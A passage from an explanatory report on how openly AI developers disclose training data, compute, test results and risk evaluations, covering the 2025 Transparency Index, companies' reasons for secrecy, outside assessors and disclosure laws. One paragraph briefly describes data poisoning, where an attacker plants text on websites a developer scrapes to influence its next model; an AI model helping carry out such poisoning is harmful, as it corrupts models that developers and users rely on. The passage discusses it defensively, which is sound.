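| Tests of capabilities | 12 | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
| Tests of risks | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) | 1 (IBM) |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) | 0 |
| Train-test overlap | 0 | – |

Capability and risk results earned a point only if the company published them when it released the model, so some companies without the point may have published them later. The last row matters for every company in the first row, because overlap could have inflated any of their capability scores.

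The information needed to rebuild a model is even scarcer. Five indicators cover the properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether a third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could reassemble it. The average score on these was 15%. IBM earned half of the points awarded, and eight companies earned none. IBM was also the only company that released code for training and running its model.

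The average for compute was 26%, and again a few companies earned most of the points. IBM and Writer each earned all nine. The other 11 companies earned 12 points between them, seven of them for naming the provider of the computers. They earned five of a possible 88 points for everything else about compute, including the amount, the energy and the training time.

Only IBM and Writer stated how much compute their final training runs used. Developers disclose the least about compute for the models that probably used the most, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. So the companies that raised the average are not the ones whose results outsiders most want to check.

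### Open weights without the data

Open developers scored higher than closed ones in 2025, averaging 50 against 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for that entire lead. The other three open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average just under 30, which is below the closed developers' average, and their models are among the most influential open-weight models in the world.

A company that releases a model's weights also reveals its architecture, which people need to know to run it, and its size, because anyone can count the weights. All five open developers therefore earned at least three of the four points for information about the model, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. But a company has to decide separately whether to publish anything about the training data, the energy used or the tests it ran before release.

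Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta mostly chose not to disclose details about their data and risks. Each earned one of the five points for data properties, by stating the size of its dataset. Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned two of the 12 points for disclosing how they acquired their data, compared with three for Anthropic and four for Google. Of the five points for risks, Alibaba earned none and DeepSeek and Meta earned one each, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each.

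AI21 Labs went from a closed model in 2024 to one with open weights in 2025, but it disclosed the size of the training data only for the 2024 model.

A second measure gives a similar result. The testing company Artificial Analysis rates the openness of individual models, and Stanford HAI reports that only two, Olmo 3 32B Think and K2 Think, earned any points for disclosing the data used in their initial broad training. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored zero on that criterion, although all three are free to download.

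## Do the companies have good reasons to withhold?

The companies have good reasons to withhold some information, above all the details of how to build an expensive model. Those reasons are much weaker for most of what outsiders need to check a test score, because that information would do little to help a rival or an attacker.

### The case for secrecy

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the company's silence about GPT-4 the day after its release. He told James Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that the model had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build, and that many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, but he expected that to change as models became capable of great harm. He also gave competition as the main reason in another interview, *With GPT-4,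 OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'* (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI's founders, including Sutskever, had promised in 2015 to collaborate freely with others, but he now said they had been wrong.

In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he also gave the best argument against his own position. Openness, he said, stops a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology. He answered that whether to release a model openly depends on how capable it is. He said that releasing weak models openly is good, but that it would be irresponsible to release one that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from renting the space to hiring the technicians. He thought the models of 2023 were well short of that.

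The safety concern has grown since then, as he predicted. Wan and colleagues note that by 2025 several companies said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before release. But his argument applies best to weights, because anyone who has them can misuse them directly. A terrorist group that learned how many words GPT-4 was trained on would still need the text itself, engineers and thousands of chips to build a similar model.

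The competitive argument is stronger than critics tend to allow, because developers can spend much of a model's budget on finding out what works. By IBM's estimate, only $2 million of its Granite model's $10 million cost went on the final run of broad training. The company spent the same again on searching for good training settings and $4 million on processing data. A rival with the full recipe could skip much of that. (The proportions vary, as Writer puts about $6 million of its $7–8 million down to computing and only $1.5 million to research and development.)

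OpenAI's leaders have not been consistent about openness. On January 31, 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled the industry with an open-weight model, Sam Altman said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on the issue and that he favoured publishing more of its research, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI's score on the Index fell by 14 points that year.

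### What the companies told the Index

In 2025 many companies told the Index team why they withheld information, which they had rarely done before. Anthropic gave the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged not disclosing 33 items.

Google acknowledged 30 and gave specific reasons for some of them. It said details of its training data could help people poison that data, and details of compute and architecture could expose trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models. It also said the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects, and it called the total cost of a model highly confidential.

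Google's most interesting argument is that facts which look harmless one at a time can reveal a lot together. There is a simple reason to believe this. For a standard model that uses all its weights on every token, training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Anyone who knows two of these can work out the third. Suppose a company discloses that it used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 500 billion weights. A rival can then calculate that it trained on about 20 trillion tokens, and so learn how the company balances the size of a model against the amount of data.

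But this is an argument against publishing all three numbers. A company that published only its compute would leave rivals with one equation and two unknowns. They might narrow down the answer by guessing the model's size from the speed and price of the service, but they can already make that guess.

These explanations leave out lawsuits, though Wan and colleagues think that copyright cases discourage companies from disclosing their data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. When Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was a reason for withholding GPT-4's data, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology". He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies publish few risk tests for a similar reason, since reporting a risk may make it easier for injured customers to sue. Fear of being sued explains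 why companies withhold data but is a poor justification for it, because the people whose work was copied are among those with the best claim to know what was used.

### The case for disclosure

Liang and Bommasani argue that accountability, science and regulation all depend on disclosure. When they and their colleagues launched the Index in 2023, they cited social media as a warning, because they believed platforms' secrecy about content moderation had helped misinformation spread. The comparison supports publishing how people use a model and what harm follows, but it is little help in deciding whether a company should reveal the model's architecture.

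The 2025 paper gives more specific arguments for disclosing upstream information. It argues that outsiders need to know about the data to interpret test results, and that investors and economists need to know a model's cost to judge whether it can pay for itself. Wan and colleagues add that outsiders find this cost very hard to estimate, so only the developers can supply it.

In 2023, at least one company met each of 82 indicators. This is weaker evidence that disclosure is easy than it may seem, because the total combines ten companies with different things to protect, and no single company scored above 54.

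A comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is more persuasive, since they compete directly with similar products. In 2025 Anthropic earned a point on 13 indicators that OpenAI missed, while OpenAI earned one on only two that Anthropic missed. So Anthropic had published 13 kinds of information that OpenAI, one of its closest rivals, was withholding, and apparently suffered no serious harm. However, only two of the 13 were upstream, and both companies disclose almost nothing about the ingredients of their models.

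#### IBM as a test

IBM earned all 34 upstream points in 2025, so a commercial developer can disclose this information. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences between companies mostly reflect their own choices rather than industry-wide pressures.

That conclusion may be too strong, because IBM has unusual incentives. Disclosure helps it sell Granite, because its customers are businesses that take on some of the model's risks when they build on it, and because it advertises Granite by contrasting it with models "trained on pirated data". The other two companies at the top of the 2025 table, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. A company whose customers mostly want the most capable chatbot gains less from disclosure and has more to lose.

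IBM's model is also small and cheap compared with the leading ones. Publishing the recipe for a $10 million model gives away at most $10 million worth of work, and rivals with stronger models have little reason to copy it. The same is true of Marin, Liang's own open-development project, which shares its data, code and experiments as it trains its models. Both projects show that disclosure is feasible, but not how much a company at the frontier would lose by it.

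### Which facts would help a rival or an attacker?

Nobody has measured how much harm each kind of disclosure does, so the ratings here are rough judgements.

| Information | Use to a rival | Use to an attacker | Use to outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mix of training data and how the company filtered it | High | Some | Rebuild the model, search for test questions |
| Detailed architecture and training method | High | Low | Rebuild the model |
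| Total training compute | Low on its own | Very low | Tell better methods from bigger spending |
| Train-test overlap | Very low | None | Correct an inflated score |
| Code and prompts for ordinary capability tests | Low | None | Rerun the test |
| Questions from tests of dangerous abilities | Low | Possibly high | Rerun the test |
| How long each version will stay available | None | None | Plan studies that others can repeat |

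Google's concern about data poisoning is reasonable. An attacker who knows which websites a company collects can plant text there to try to influence the next model. This can't affect a model that is already trained, so the danger depends on the company using the same sources again. The risk is a reason to withhold a list of sources, or to publish it late, but not to hide the dataset's size or mix of languages.

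Companies have the weakest case for withholding train-test overlap. They could publish a single percentage for each test without naming any source, but none of the 13 did in 2025. One likely reason is that a company that published a high figure would look worse than competitors that published nothing. Requiring every company to publish its figures would remove that disadvantage.

Companies have better reasons to withhold some test materials than others. Many capability results come from public benchmarks, so releasing the code and prompts would give little away. A company that writes its own questions has a fair reason to keep them private, because once they are online they may enter the training data of later models. Questions about making weapons could themselves be dangerous.

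Companies can disclose some information even about security, where secrecy seems most natural. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed to the Index how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues believe that sharing this level of detail weakens security little, if at all.

### The call to publish training compute

In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (December 7, 2026), Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler called on companies to publish the training compute of every model. The three work at Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems. They quote Altman's promise that OpenAI would be "extremely transparent" and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Companies might need time to set up a system for reporting security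 incidents, but they already have the training compute figures.

Their argument is about forecasting. AI improves because companies use more compute and researchers find better methods. More compute requires chip factories, power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. Better methods face no such limits, so if they are the main cause, progress could continue very quickly and leave governments little time to react. Outsiders cannot tell whether compute or methods matter more. Epoch AI estimates compute indirectly, but its figures can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026) adds in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half the notable models have no estimate, and that no company has reported a compute figure for any of the leading ones.

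A reader replied to Ritchie that companies count operations in different ways, so their figures would not be comparable. That problem looks solvable, because the Frontier Model Forum already has a method for counting them. Google told the Index team that it endorses the method, though it won't publish the result.

Anthropic had already given a partial answer. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company said that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. Another user pointed out that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

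Even this rough limit matters for policy. Some proposed international agreements would monitor only the largest computing clusters, and backslashN worries that they would fail if smaller ones are enough to build dangerous models. The same example suggests a drawback of disclosure that the Our World in Data article does not raise in its main argument: would-be competitors who see a low figure learn that they have the resources to try.

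Outsiders would still have to trust the company that a published total was accurate. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI development, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland wants to make agreements to slow AI development enforceable.

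### Showing the evidence to selected outsiders

A company can also let a few outsiders see what it will not publish. In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and two Stanford colleagues proposed a version of this in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. Researchers would apply to a review board for access to a model or its data. The board would advise the developer, which would make the final decision.

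Two companies have recently given outside assessors access on broader terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

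Such arrangements largely resolve the competitive objection, since an assessor can inspect a training recipe without passing it on. They would work particularly well for measuring train-test overlap. If the company agreed, an assessor with access to the training data could search it for test questions and publish only the percentage found.

Audits work less well where experts disagree about what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. She wants the evidence made public because researchers cannot develop safety standards from judgements they cannot inspect.

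Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry, universities and civil society, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels, which cannot create the trust that public disclosure can. It reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 developers and found that the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not about how often harms and serious incidents occur.

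The objection about trust is hard to test. A more practical objection is that six METR employees can check a result once, whereas publication lets thousands of researchers look for mistakes, including people the company would never have invited. But not every reader needs the same material. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that benchmark results may help AI researchers and customers but mean little to most investors and policymakers. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope advises it.

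### What the law requires companies to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of foundation models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The duty began in August 2025, but the Act allowed no penalties until August 2, 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026 that none of the leading developers had published a summary (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). They assessed five summaries from other projects and found that four met the Act's standard, including one for Hugging Face's SmolLM, while the fifth, for Microsoft's Phi, did not. They argue that if small teams can write an adequate summary, large companies can too.

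Wan and colleagues expect the duty to raise future Index scores, partly because they matched their questions about data to the EU template. Otherwise, they say, the Act requires little public disclosure. Companies can comply by following a Code of Practice, which encourages them to publish some of the information they must document but cannot require them to. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed part of it. Bommasani, as Wan and colleagues disclose, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the Code, so he helped set rules for companies he also scores.

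In the United States, the proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers publish about their training data and models. Wan and colleagues say the bill drew on the first Index.

Securities law already requires companies that want to sell shares to the public to disclose some information. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) write in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 gave outsiders their first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, and these sales bring in over 40% of Anthropic's revenue. The filing does not break down Anthropic's payments to the three companies or its earnings through them.

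California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets, and it does not require them to publish their training data or compute. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 did not exceed that amount.
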